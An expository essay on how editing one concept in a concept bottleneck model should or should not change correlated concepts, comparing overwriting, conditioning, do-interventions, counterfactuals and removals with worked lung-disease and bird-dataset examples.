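# When editing one concept in a neural network should change correlated concepts, and when it should not

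## What a concept edit is and how it can reach other concepts

In research on interpretable machine learning, a concept is a variable that a person can name and check, such as "smoker" for a patient or "yellow wing" for a bird. A concept edit is any deliberate change to the value or representation of a concept inside a model. Papers usually call it an intervention. Some neural networks allow one kind of concept edit by predicting a list of concepts, letting a user overwrite entries, and then using the list to produce their final answer. For example, if a radiologist notices that a network has marked a bone spur where the x-ray shows only an artefact, she can delete that entry and get a new diagnosis without retraining the network.

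Concepts usually vary together with other concepts. Smokers have higher rates of both bronchitis and lung cancer, and birds with yellow breasts often have yellow crowns. Every edit therefore raises the question of which concepts the user didn't edit should also change, and by how much. Propagation is any change that the edit causes in those other concepts. It is intended propagation if the stated meaning of the edit requires it, and collateral change otherwise. Missed propagation is the absence of a change that the edit requires.

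### The concept bottleneck model

The standard design comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020). A concept predictor $g$ maps the input $x$ to a list of concept values, $\hat{c} = g(x)$, and a label predictor $f$ maps that list to the final answer, $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$. The label predictor receives nothing else, so information from the input can affect the answer only through the concept values (hence "bottleneck"). Building such a model from an ordinary network requires only resizing a layer to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty when a unit's value differs from a human annotator's label for its concept.

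A bottleneck model can be about as accurate as an ordinary network. On knee x-rays with ten clinical concepts, Koh and colleagues measured a typical error in the arthritis grade, on a scale from 0 to 3, of 0.418 for a bottleneck model and 0.441 for an ordinary network. The best bottleneck model misidentified the species in 19.9% of bird photographs, and the ordinary network did so in 17.5%.

At test time a user can replace any of the predicted values. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the result of editing a set $\mathcal{S}$ of concepts as

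$$\tilde{c} = \{\hat{c}_{\setminus \mathcal{S}},\, c_{\mathcal{S}}\}, \qquad \hat{y} = f(\tilde{c}).$$

The list $\tilde{c}$ holds the true values for the concepts in $\mathcal{S}$ and the old predictions for the rest. The label predictor then runs again on this list, but the concept predictor does not. On the knee x-rays, supplying the true values of two concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

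Some later models add a residual channel, a direct path from the input to the label that bypasses the named concepts. They do this because the concept list leaves out information that matters for the task. Koh and colleagues warned that this channel prevents clean edits, since it may still carry the old value of a concept the user has overwritten.

### Hard values, soft values and vectors

The label predictor can read concept values that are hard (0 or 1) or soft (graded). A soft value is either a probability, such as 0.83, or a logit, the raw score from which the network computes that probability. Hard values and probabilities are easy to edit because the user can replace them with the true 0 or 1. Logits are harder to edit because no finite logit corresponds to a probability of exactly 1.

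Koh and colleagues collected each concept's logits over the training data. To switch a concept on, they set its logit to the 95th percentile of those values, and to switch it off, they set it to the 5th. If the 95th percentile for "yellow crown" were 3, the edit would set the probability of a yellow crown to about 0.95. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) still applies this rule of thumb to soft concepts.

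The rule's inventors admit that it is somewhat arbitrary. When they trained a bird model whose label predictor took probabilities instead of logits as input, edits worked better, but the error before any edit rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* that if a concept's logit already lies beyond the chosen percentile, a user who confirms that the concept is present lowers its probability.

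Hard values avoid these problems, but Shin and colleagues found that models using them start with a higher task error, partly because soft values can pass extra information to the label predictor. This is an example of information leakage, in which a concept's predicted value or representation carries information about the label or other concepts beyond what the concept's true value carries.

Concept embeddings go further in the soft direction. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, gave each concept two vectors, $\mathbf{u}_i$ for "true" and $\mathbf{w}_i$ for "false", and mixed them into a single vector $\mathbf{m}_i$ according to the predicted probability $\hat{p}_i$:

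$$\mathbf{m}_i = \hat{p}_i\,\mathbf{u}_i + (1-\hat{p}_i)\,\mathbf{w}_i.$$

Suppose the model gives a concept a probability $\hat{p}_i$ of 0.1, and an expert who knows that the concept is present sets $\hat{p}_i$ to 1. The label predictor now receives the pure "true" vector instead of a blend of one tenth "true" and nine tenths "false". Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues made random edits of this kind throughout training to prepare the label predictor for such jumps.

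The vectors' extra capacity improves accuracy when the concept list is incomplete. It also makes leakage more likely, because the network computes every concept's vectors from the same internal summary of the image. In one comparison with a single training run per design, *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reported leakage between pairs of concepts of 0.0240 for an embedding model and 0.0124 for a standard bottleneck model. A model without leakage would score zero.

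### The yellow warbler

In an example from Vandenhirtz and colleagues, a bottleneck model mispredicts the concept "yellow primary colour" for a photograph of a yellow warbler, a bird that is yellow nearly all over. When a user sets that concept to 1, the probability of the class "yellow warbler" goes up, but the model's estimate for "yellow crown" does not change. A person who learned that a bird was mainly yellow would think a yellow crown more likely, and raising the model's estimate for it too would have further increased the probability of the correct species.

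The formula for $\tilde{c}$ shows why an edit changes no other concept. The concept predictor learned from photographs in which yellow bodies and yellow crowns go together, so its first estimates reflect the correlation. But it has already run when the user makes the edit, and changing one entry of the list does not affect the others. Concept embeddings do not change this, since the edit replaces one concept's vector and leaves the other probabilities alone. (Koh and colleagues use "propagating" an edit to mean passing it on to the final prediction. Here it means passing it on to other concepts.) Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, still describe this as the behaviour of typical bottleneck models. In their example, knowing that a patient smokes should raise the estimate for lung cancer.

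Correcting concepts one at a time takes the user a lot of work. On the bird photographs, Shin and colleagues had to correct 43 randomly chosen concepts to halve the task error. Correcting the most uncertain predictions first reduced that number to 12, but each correction still fixed only one concept. Researchers already propagate some corrections by hand. When a user gives a bird's true wing colour, Koh and colleagues set all the wing-colour concepts together, so turning on "black wing" also turns off "red wing". The crown concepts are outside that group and don't change.

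### Networks that share one hidden layer

The hidden layers of an ordinary network hold long vectors of numbers. Any concepts in them are spread across many units, so there is no list of concepts to overwrite. To read a concept out, researchers train a probe, a small separate model that predicts the concept from the hidden vector. Probes are less accurate than a purpose-built bottleneck. On the bird data, Koh and colleagues found that linear probes got 9% of concept values wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models.

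Editing a concept through a probe is harder than reading it. Koh and colleagues thought it was unclear how to change the network's state with respect to one concept alone. In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) proposed a procedure for editing, with doctors and chest x-rays in mind. They search for a hidden vector that is close to the original and gives the desired probe readings, and the rest of the network then computes its answer from that vector.

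All the probes read the same vector, so changing it to edit one concept can shift the readings for others, depending on how that layer represents the concepts. A doctor who wants only to remove "edema" may also lower the reading for another finding that often accompanies it. She can set a target for every concept, including targets that keep the other readings unchanged, but the search balances these targets against staying close to the original vector and may not meet them exactly. She also cannot protect a concept that has no trained probe.

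A standard bottleneck model isolates the edited concept completely, so it is prone to leaving correlated concepts unchanged when they should change. In an ordinary network the concepts are entangled, so the usual risk is that an edit also changes concepts that should stay the same.

### Three datasets that keep returning

Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB) has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Non-expert crowdworkers marked 312 yes-or-no attributes on each photograph, and they often disagreed, for instance on whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues resolved these disagreements by majority vote within each species, so if most crow photographs were marked as showing black wings, every crow photograph got that label. They then kept the 112 attributes present in at least ten species, and most later work does the same.

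Because the vote gives all birds of a species the same labels, the dataset contains at most 200 different combinations of concepts. Some labels describe parts that the photograph does not show. For one experiment with human participants, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) kept only photographs in which every relevant body part was clearly visible. Other labels are false for the bird in the picture. For example, Shin and colleagues found black terns whose white underparts the vote had labelled black. An edit that sets a concept to its "true value" in CUB therefore uses the value for a typical member of the species.

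CelebA has more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, each labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as "smiling", "young" and "wearing lipstick". Papers pick a handful of these as concepts (Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used six), so two results on CelebA may concern quite different concepts.

The Asia network is an artificial model of lung disease with eight yes-or-no variables and eight causal links, published by the statisticians Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter in 1988. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) uses data on 10,000 imaginary patients drawn from it. The data contain no pictures, so the researchers gave their neural networks something to decode by scrambling each patient's values through another network and adding noise. Asia is tiny, but its causal links are known exactly, unlike those among the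 features of birds or faces.

### Causal graphs

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. In the Asia network, arrows run from "smoker" to "lung cancer" and "bronchitis", and from "bronchitis" to "dyspnea" (shortness of breath). A concept's ancestors are its direct and indirect causes, and its descendants are its direct and indirect effects, so "smoker" is an ancestor of "dyspnea". "Smoker" is also a common cause of lung cancer and bronchitis, so the two diseases are correlated in the data although neither causes the other.

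The graph distinguishes observing a value from setting it. In a made-up example, half of all patients smoke. Bronchitis affects 60% of smokers and 30% of non-smokers, and lung cancer affects 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers. If a doctor learns that a patient has bronchitis, the chance that the patient smokes rises from one half to two thirds, and the chance of lung cancer rises from 5.5% to 7%. This is conditioning, which means updating beliefs about every other concept, including causes, after learning the value of one.

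Suppose instead that somebody gave a randomly chosen patient bronchitis, say by infection. The patient may well become short of breath, but the chance of being a smoker stays at one half and the chance of lung cancer at 5.5%. Setting a variable from outside in this way is a do-intervention, written $do(X = x)$. De Felice and colleagues explain that one computes its effects by deleting every arrow that points into the variable and working out the consequences in the remaining graph, so only the variable's descendants can change. Likewise, in *CausalVAE* (2020), an image-generating model built around a causal graph, editing "beard" in a face leaves its cause, "gender", unchanged.

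A bottleneck model has a causal graph that describes its computation and may look nothing like the causal structure of the world. Arrows run from the input to each concept and from each concept to the label, but not between concepts. Overwriting a concept is a do-intervention on this graph. It cuts the concept off from the input, and only the label can change as a result, because no arrows connect the concepts. Treating this graph as a description of the world leads to mistakes. De Felice and colleagues note that if "cough" and "smoker" both feed a lung cancer prediction, someone might conclude that coughing less would reduce the risk of cancer.

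Koh and colleagues stated explicitly that their edits change the value of a predicted concept within the model, not the concept in reality. In their example, arthritis causes a knee to swell, but inducing swelling in a healthy knee would not cause arthritis. Swelling is still good evidence of arthritis, so replacing a wrong swelling prediction with the true value can improve the predicted grade. Similarly, painting a warbler's body yellow would not change its crown, but a user who sets "yellow primary colour" to 1 is reporting what she sees in the photograph.

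## What should follow from an edit: corrections, hypothetical changes and removals

The same edit can call for different changes to correlated concepts, depending on what the user means by it. Suppose a doctor sets the concept "lung cancer" to true for a patient, and the model's estimated probability that he smokes rises from 30% to 81%. If she is reporting a biopsy result, the rise may be right, since most people with lung cancer smoke. If she is asking what would happen if he developed lung cancer, the rise is an error, because lung cancer doesn't cause people to smoke.

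We have to state what an edit means before we can say whether changing another concept, or leaving it unchanged, is damage. A correction replaces a wrong prediction with the true value for the same input. A hypothetical change gives the concept a value it doesn't have, to find out what would follow. A removal makes the model stop using or representing the concept, without giving it a new value. These meanings need different rules, which give conflicting results even on a graph with four concepts.

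### Four concepts and one edit

In this invented example, smoking ($S$) causes lung cancer ($L$) and bronchitis ($B$), and lung cancer causes a cough ($C$). To keep the arithmetic short, bronchitis does not cause a cough. The probabilities are

$$P(S)=0.3,\quad P(L\mid S)=0.2,\quad P(L\mid \neg S)=0.02,$$
$$P(C\mid L)=0.8,\quad P(C\mid \neg L)=0.2,\quad P(B\mid S)=0.6,\quad P(B\mid \neg S)=0.3.$$

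In a group of 1,000 patients who fit these figures exactly, 60 of the 300 smokers and 14 of the 700 non-smokers have cancer, 74 in all. About 244 patients cough, 59 with cancer and 185 without. Bronchitis affects 180 smokers and 210 non-smokers, 390 in all. In this example, the model's input is uninformative, so its estimates for a new patient are these base rates. (An informative x-ray would change the starting estimates but not the rules.) The user now sets $L$ to true.

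Overwriting the lung cancer value leaves smoking at 0.30, cough at 0.24 and bronchitis at 0.39. The label predictor therefore receives values describing a patient who certainly has lung cancer but has only a 24% chance of a cough, although 80% of people with lung cancer have one.

Overwriting is still the right rule for someone who only wants to know how the label predictor reacts to one entry. It would also be right for corrections if the concepts were independent of each other given the input, because learning the true value of one would then give no information about the others. Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Concept Graph Models* that standard bottleneck models assume this independence, and that the assumption fails in most real tasks.

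Conditioning keeps the patients who fit the new fact and discards the other 926. Of the 74 who remain, 60 smoke:

$$P(S\mid L)=\frac{0.3\times 0.2}{0.3\times 0.2+0.7\times 0.02}=\frac{0.060}{0.074}\approx 0.81.$$

The estimate for cough rises to 0.80, which is simply $P(C\mid L)$. For bronchitis, one averages over smokers and non-smokers in their new proportions:

$$P(B\mid L)=0.81\times 0.6+0.19\times 0.3\approx 0.54.$$

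The doctor's estimate for smoking changed because smoking causes cancer, and her estimate for cough changed because cancer causes cough. Bronchitis is a sibling of cancer, meaning that the two share a cause, and its estimate changed only because the estimate for smoking did. If the doctor already knew that the patient didn't smoke, the cancer diagnosis wouldn't change her estimate for bronchitis from 0.30, the figure for non-smokers.

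The do-intervention gives cancer to all 1,000 patients, regardless of their other traits. Of these, 300 still smoke and 390 still have bronchitis, but 800 now cough, because coughing is an effect of cancer.

| Rule | Smoking (cause) | Cough (effect) | Bronchitis (sibling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Conditioning | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Do-intervention | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.39 |

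All the rules that propagate an edit give the same result for the cough. They give different results for the cause and the sibling, and the researchers who build these models also disagree about both.

### A hypothetical change for one patient

The do-intervention gives an average over the whole population. A doctor looking at a scan usually already knows something about the particular patient, so the question "what if this patient had cancer?" calls for a counterfactual, which combines the hypothetical change with the facts of the case.

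The standard method, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, has three steps. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) describes them in terms of background conditions, all the influences on a person that the graph leaves out. The first step, abduction, infers those conditions from the observations. The second, action, sets the concept and cuts it off from its causes. The third, prediction, recomputes the concept's effects while holding the inferred background conditions fixed.

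Take a non-smoker who has bronchitis but neither cancer nor a cough. Abduction requires an account of how coughs arise. Suppose people's cough thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. People without cancer cough if their threshold is below 0.2, and people with cancer cough if it is below 0.8. This patient has no cancer and isn't coughing, so her threshold is between 0.2 and 1. The action step sets $L$ to true. In the prediction step, she is still a non-smoker with bronchitis, and she coughs if her threshold is below 0.8, which has a probability of $0.6/0.8=0.75$.

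That is a little lower than the do-intervention's 0.80, because she hasn't coughed so far, which is weak evidence that she resists coughing. The two methods differ more on smoking and bronchitis. The do-intervention gives the population averages, 0.30 and 0.39, while the counterfactual keeps this patient's actual values, 0 and 1.

The figure of 0.75 assumes the threshold mechanism, which the seven probabilities don't establish. Suppose instead that the 20% of people who would cough without cancer are exactly the 20% who would not cough with it. This is medically absurd, but it matches every probability in the example and makes the patient certain to cough. Other mechanisms give any value between 0.75 and 1. A dataset of observed concepts can't determine the correct mechanism, which is why De Felice and colleagues say that counterfactuals require detailed knowledge of the causal mechanisms.

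Some concept models avoid this difficulty because their counterfactuals are about the model itself. Dominici and colleagues ran the three steps on a face that their model had classed as smiling, not attractive, and without lipstick or heavy makeup. Setting "wearing lipstick" to true also switched "attractive" and "heavy makeup" to true. This is correct by construction as a description of how the model infers one concept from another, but doubtful as a claim about the person in the photograph, since putting on lipstick doesn't apply the rest of the makeup. Dominici and colleagues state explicitly that their graph describes the model's inferences and need not match the world, so reading the output as a prediction about a person changes the meaning of the edit.

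### Is a correction an observation or an action?

Vandenhirtz and colleagues treat a correction as an observation. Their stochastic concept bottleneck models condition all the other concepts on the value the user supplies, using correlations learned from data. De Felice and colleagues, who built the causally reliable bottleneck models, describe a correction as a do-intervention that sets a concept to its true value. Chen and Zhao also write corrections as do-interventions. Dominici and colleagues give corrections and do-interventions separate names, but in their models both change only the descendants of the edited concept.

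The disagreement doesn't always show in the examples that motivate these papers. Chen and Zhao's example edits smoking, which has no causes in the four-concept graph, so conditioning on it and setting it by a do-intervention both change cancer to 0.20 and bronchitis to 0.60. The yellow warbler is a better test because only conditioning would raise the estimate for its crown.

The case for conditioning is that a correction gives the model new information about a patient who already had cancer. Among the 1,000 patients, a truthful correction can apply only to the 74 who have cancer, and 60 of those smoke. A model that keeps its estimate of the probability of smoking at 0.30 will be badly calibrated for the patients whose predictions doctors correct. De Felice and colleagues themselves distinguish between observing a value and setting it, and a doctor who reads a biopsy report has observed one.

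Database theorists met this distinction decades ago. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1991), in *On the Difference between Updating a Knowledge Base and Revising It*, separated two ways of adding a fact to a store of beliefs. In the 1992 printing they define revision as taking in new information about a static world, and update as bringing the beliefs up to date after the world has changed. Their example of an update is a command to increase Joe's salary by 5%. They argued that no single set of rules for changing beliefs suits every application, and that the accepted rules for revision need drastic modification before they can describe updates. (Their terms can confuse readers who know statistics, where "updating" usually means conditioning, which is a form of revision.)

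The warbler shows how revision and update differ. Suppose we know only that a bird's body and crown are either both yellow or both not. If we learn that the body is yellow, we revise our beliefs by ruling out the second case, and conclude that the crown is yellow too. If somebody paints the body yellow, we have to update both cases, and in one of them the bird now has a yellow body and a dark crown, so we still don't know the crown's colour. A correction is a revision, and the probabilistic version of revision is conditioning. The probabilistic version of update is the do-intervention.

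One defence of the do reading is that overwriting a concept is a do-intervention on the model's own graph. This defence is less convincing for a causally reliable bottleneck model, because De Felice and colleagues design its graph to match real causes and effects. Cutting the arrow from smoking to cancer in such a graph implies that a patient's cancer had nothing to do with his smoking.

Their more serious objection is that stochastic bottleneck models alter concepts through spurious correlations. They say their own models change only causally related concepts. To show why this matters, they trained models on pictures of coloured digits in which every odd digit was green, then reversed the colours in the test pictures. If a user confirmed that a test digit was green, a model that relied on correlations in the training data would wrongly become more confident that the digit was odd. De Felice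 and colleagues' procedure initially included the link between colour and parity, but removed it after querying a language model. When they corrected the number concept, their model identified parity correctly about 90% of the time, the largest improvement of any model they compared.

It was right to drop that link, because it didn't hold in the test pictures. But the link between cancer and bronchitis isn't causal either, and it will hold for new patients as long as smoking causes both. A rule that blocks every path except those from cause to effect removes this useful correlation along with the accidental one.

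The objection is partly right, as a change of population shows. Suppose a hospital moves the model to a clinic where 20% of patients smoke instead of 30%. Among cancer patients there, 71% smoke. The model's conditioned estimate of 81% is too high, but it is much closer than the original 30%. In a clinic where only 10% smoke, the correct figure is 53%, and leaving the estimate at 30% is slightly more accurate than raising it to 81%. The cough estimate of 80% is correct in both clinics, because the effect of cancer on coughing doesn't depend on how many people smoke. Estimates for effects therefore stay more accurate when the population changes than estimates for causes and siblings. This is a good reason to distrust old base rates in a new setting, but not to treat a correction as an action.

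Using a causal graph doesn't commit anyone to do-interventions either. The figure of 0.81 came from applying Bayes' rule to the causal graph. A developer could remove the links she considers accidental, keep smoking as a common cause, and condition using the graph that remains. She would accept both De Felice and colleagues' point about spurious correlations and Vandenhirtz and colleagues' point about what a correction means.

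The published experiments don't settle the matter, because they mostly measure downstream effects. De Felice and colleagues corrected concepts from the top of the graph down and plotted the accuracy of the variables below. In that order, the user corrects causes before their effects, so conditioning has little left to improve upstream. Dominici and colleagues report that seven corrections on the celebrity faces raised the accuracy of the uncorrected concepts and labels by about 15 percentage points, but they counted only descendants of the corrected concepts. A test could distinguish the rules by correcting an effect and then checking whether the estimates for its causes and siblings had become more accurate.

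Until there is such evidence, the meaning of the edit should determine which other concepts change. When someone corrects a concept to its true value and the input is unchanged, the model should condition on that value, using correlations that hold for the people or pictures at hand. A developer who doesn't trust those correlations may reasonably update only the concept's effects. She should then describe leaving its causes unchanged as a missed update that she accepted for safety, not as the correct result.

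### When the person making the correction is unsure

The discussion so far has assumed that the user is certain. Vandenhirtz and colleagues note that most work treats people as oracles, but that Collins and colleagues (2023) explored the benefits of letting them express uncertainty. Chen and Zhao's formula also allows for uncertainty. It replaces the model's prediction with a probability distribution, whose values they normally set to 0 or 1 but say could be in between.

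Suppose a radiologist is 90% sure that a patient has lung cancer. If that is her final judgement, with the base rate and all other evidence taken into account, the model should average its estimates for a patient with cancer and a patient without it, weighted 90% and 10%. The chance of smoking is 0.81 with cancer and 0.26 without it, so the updated chance is $0.9\times 0.81+0.1\times 0.26\approx 0.76$. The same calculation gives 0.74 for cough and 0.53 for bronchitis.

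But she may mean only that what she saw on the scan is nine times as likely if the patient has cancer as if he doesn't. Her evidence then has to be combined with the base rate of 7.4%, which gives a 42% chance of cancer and a 49% chance that the patient smokes. Because the two meanings of "90%" lead to very different results, an interface that accepts uncertain corrections has to make clear which one it is asking for.

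### Hypothetical changes that reach back to causes

People sometimes revise causes when they imagine a change. Someone who is told that a non-smoker is free of cancer might say, "if she'd had lung cancer, she would probably have been a smoker." Philosophers call this a backtracking counterfactual, because the speaker reasons back from the imagined fact to what might have caused it.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues explain that in a deterministic world, if something had turned out differently, either the causal laws must have failed at some point or the background conditions must have been different. A do-intervention breaks the law that normally determines the edited concept and keeps all the background conditions. Backtracking keeps the laws and changes the background conditions as little as possible.

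Their numerical example has a variable $X$, a variable $Y$ that equals $X$ plus noise, and a variable $Z$ that equals $X+Y$ plus noise. The observed values are 1, 2 and 2. When $Y$ is changed to 3, the ordinary three-step counterfactual leaves $X$ at 1 and raises $Z$ to 3. Backtracking also requires a source for the extra unit in $Y$. If it came from the noise in $Y$, the result is the same. If it came from $X$, then $X$ would have been 2 and $Z$ would have been 4. If both contributed equally, $X$ would have been 1.5 and $Z$ would have been 3.5.

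So backtracking has no single answer until we specify which background conditions could most easily have been different. Von Kügelgen and colleagues express this as a probability distribution over alternative conditions, given the actual ones. One extreme choice is to ignore what happened and use the ordinary base rates. For the non-smoker without cancer, this gives a 0.81 chance that she would have smoked, the same result as conditioning. Less extreme choices give her actual history some weight.

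Backtracking suits some questions better than others. The philosopher James Woodward, whom von Kügelgen and colleagues quote, considers it important for diagnosis but would not use it to ask whether one thing causes another. In psychological experiments they review, people were more likely to backtrack if the question explicitly concerned the causes of the imagined event, and most did not if it concerned the effects. A box labelled "what if?" could be used for either kind of question. "What would happen if this patient developed cancer?" is about effects, so smoking stays fixed, while "What would have been different about this patient if she'd had cancer?" invites backtracking. For an unexplained hypothetical change, keeping the causes fixed is the safer default, since people planning treatments or actions want to know about effects.

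Backtracking answers also can't confirm that a model has the direction of causation right. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that models can give identical backtracking answers whether they have $X$ causing $Y$, $Y$ causing $X$ or a hidden factor causing both.

### Removing a concept

Removing "lung cancer" gives the model no information about the patient, so its average estimates for smoking, cough and bronchitis should stay at 0.30, 0.24 and 0.39. The removal should change how the model's estimates depend on cancer, which it can do in more than one way.

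A developer may want only to delete the cancer entry and let the model predict cough from whatever remains. The estimate would then be 0.32 for smokers and 0.21 for non-smokers, a difference that exists only because smoking causes cancer. If the developer wants cancer to have no influence on the cough estimate, even indirectly, the model must estimate 0.24 for everyone, which removes the influence of smoking as well.

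A still stronger demand is that the model's remaining concepts contain no information about whether a patient has cancer. In this example, meeting that demand means losing other information too. Cancer has a probability of 0.20 in smokers and 0.02 in non-smokers, so anyone who can read the smoking concept can make a better guess about cancer. Bronchitis is also slightly informative, since 10% of patients with bronchitis have cancer, compared with about 6% of the rest. When concepts are correlated, an instruction to erase cancer and leave every other concept intact is therefore contradictory, and whoever gives it has to specify which other concepts may lose information.

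Dominici and colleagues offer a procedure, which they call blocking, for the weaker aim of stopping a concept's influence. They fix all the concept's direct effects with do-interventions, then change the concept and check that nothing further downstream changes. In their causal models the remaining influence was exactly zero on all four datasets, as expected, because fixing a concept in these models deletes the arrows that lead into it. In standard bottleneck models, 98% to 100% of the influence remained, and in a concept embedding model it rose to 106% on the celebrity faces dataset.

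De Felice and colleagues used the same idea on an invented hiring decision, in which "attractive" affected "qualified" and "qualified" affected "should be hired". After they fixed "qualified", attractiveness had no effect on the decision in their model but still shifted it by about 15 percentage points in a stochastic bottleneck model. But fixing "qualified" also removes every legitimate influence that passes through it. In the four-concept example, blocking cancer would mean fixing the cough at a constant, so the model could no longer predict who is likely to cough.

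### Concepts that are part of other concepts

All these rules assume that a user can imagine changing one concept while the others stay as they are. For some pairs of concepts this makes no sense. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) gives the example of Martha, who says "hello" loudly. A user can't set "says hello" to false and "says hello loudly" to true, because the two are related by logic and not by cause and effect.

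*Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) gives the example of total cholesterol, which includes harmful LDL and beneficial HDL. If those were the only two kinds, nobody could set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180, since the parts add up to 190. Raising the total without specifying which kind increases is possible but ambiguous, because the patient's arteries get worse if the increase is all LDL and may get better if it is all HDL. *well defined interventions and causal variable choice* adds that the ambiguity would remain even without confounding or random error, so collecting more data would not remove it.

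The problem appears in the four-concept example if the model gains a fifth concept, "lung disease", which is true whenever a patient has cancer or bronchitis. A correction to this concept is straightforward. About 424 of the 1,000 patients have lung disease, and conditioning on it raises the probability of cancer from 0.07 to 0.17 and that of bronchitis from 0.39 to 0.92. A hypothetical change has no definite result until the user says which disease she means, because giving a healthy patient "lung disease" could mean giving him cancer, bronchitis or both. Cancer would raise his chance of a cough to 0.80, while bronchitis alone would leave it at 0.20.

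A standard do-intervention makes this worse because it cuts "lung disease" off from cancer and bronchitis and leaves both at their old values. The model may then represent a patient who has a lung disease but none of the listed diseases. The Asia network contains such a concept, "tuberculosis or lung cancer", and its graph uses the same arrows for this definition as for causes.

Philosophers of science call an intervention fat-handed if it affects other variables by routes that bypass its target. Baumgartner and Gebharter's *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* explains why this is unavoidable for wholes and their parts. On Woodward's original definition, an intervention on $X$ may affect $Y$ only by way of $X$. But a whole can't change unless at least one of its parts does, and the whole doesn't cause its own parts to change. Anything that changes the whole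 must therefore also change a part directly. In the paper's example, touching a mimosa plant triggers both the folding of its leaves and the release of potassium in its cells, and the release is part of the folding.

A part can sometimes change without altering the whole. For example, painting a black bird's crown yellow leaves its primary colour black, but its primary colour can't become yellow unless some part of it is recoloured.

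Philosophers still disagree about how to define the relation between wholes and parts. In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, Baumgartner and Casini (2025) criticise a recent theory by Carl Craver and colleagues that redescribes the whole as a link between an input and an output. Baumgartner and Casini still hold that no intervention on a whole can be surgical, that is, free of such side routes. *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution* likewise concludes that the interventions that could reveal a part-whole relation are "not surgical but fat-handed".

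Two remedies carry over to concept edits. Woodward later amended his definition so that an intervention may also produce its effects through variables that are non-causally linked to the target. For a concept model, this means letting the parts change along with the whole and not counting those changes as collateral. Beckers and colleagues provide a formal method that lists the constraints separately from the causal equations and adds an operation that disconnects a variable from its usual causes so that a constraint can determine it.

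They illustrate it with a model that records temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, where heatstroke occurs at 40°C. The patient's temperature is 35°C, or 95°F. Setting the Fahrenheit value to 104 has no solution at first, because the Celsius equation still gives 35. Disconnecting the Celsius variable from that equation lets the conversion formula set it to 40, and the model then predicts heatstroke. In the "lung disease" example, disconnecting cancer and bronchitis from smoking would remove the contradiction but not the ambiguity. The definition allows either disease, so the user would still have to choose one.

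## Finding out why concepts are correlated

The smoking example included a causal graph and exact probabilities. A developer usually has only a table of concept labels. The developer can use it to measure how strongly two concepts are correlated, but whether editing one should change the other also depends on why they are correlated.

### Five sources of correlation

Some concepts are correlated by definition. *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, 2023) reports the correlations between every pair of concepts in the CUB bird dataset. One of the strongest negative correlations was between "small" and "medium" size, because no bird can be both. One of the strongest positive correlations was between yellow underparts and a yellow belly, because the belly is part of the underparts. These relationships hold in any population, so every edit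 should preserve them. They may hold in only one direction. For example, a medium-sized bird is never small, but a bird that isn't medium-sized may be large rather than small.

Other correlations exist because one concept causes the other, as smoking causes lung cancer, or because both have a common cause. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) gives the example of beards and neckties in CelebA, which often occur together in photographs of men. Learning that someone has a beard makes it more likely that he is wearing a necktie, but growing a beard wouldn't cause him to wear one.

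How data is selected can also create a correlation. Suppose a hospital ward admits only people with a broken leg or pneumonia. Even if the two conditions are unrelated in the town, any patient on the ward without a broken leg must have pneumonia. Image collections have similar correlations because they reflect what people choose to photograph. *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort* (2024) flagged "bed" and "computer" as potentially spurious features of cat pictures, and "leash" and "frisbee" of dog pictures.

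Finally, people create correlations when they make the labels. CheXpert, a large collection of chest x-rays, marks each finding as positive, negative or uncertain. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes converting all uncertain findings to negative. If a poor image leaves two findings uncertain, this rule records both as absent, whether or not the patient has them.

| Source | Example | Should a correction change the other concept? | Should a hypothetical change? |
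|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Small and medium size | Yes | Yes |
| Causation | Smoking and lung cancer | Yes, in both directions | Only from cause to effect |
| Common cause | Beard and necktie | Yes | No |
| Selection | Broken leg and pneumonia on one ward | Only for cases selected in the same way | No |
| Labelling | Two uncertain findings recorded as absent | No | No |

One pair of concepts can have several of these sources at once, and the size of the correlation doesn't reveal the mixture.

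### How far CUB's correlations restate the species

The majority vote in CUB gives every photograph of a species the same concept labels. Write $c_{j,s}$ for the label of concept $j$ in species $s$. Among photographs with concept $i$, the share that also have concept $j$ is

$$P(c_j=1\mid c_i=1)=\sum_s P(s\mid c_i=1)\,c_{j,s}.$$

If a user reports a yellow belly, the best estimate of the probability of a yellow crown is the share of yellow-bellied photographs whose species has a yellow crown. The processed labels are the same for every photograph of a species, so their correlations come entirely from differences between species. Each species also has a unique combination of labels.

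The vote erases any variation within a species. Suppose 60% of a species' photographs show males with a black crown and a black throat, and the rest show females with neither. The vote gives both concepts to every photograph. If a user then corrects a female's crown to "not black", the original annotations would support changing the throat too. But in the processed labels, every member of this species has a black crown, so the correction is evidence for another species, and a model trained on these labels would shift the remaining concepts towards that species.

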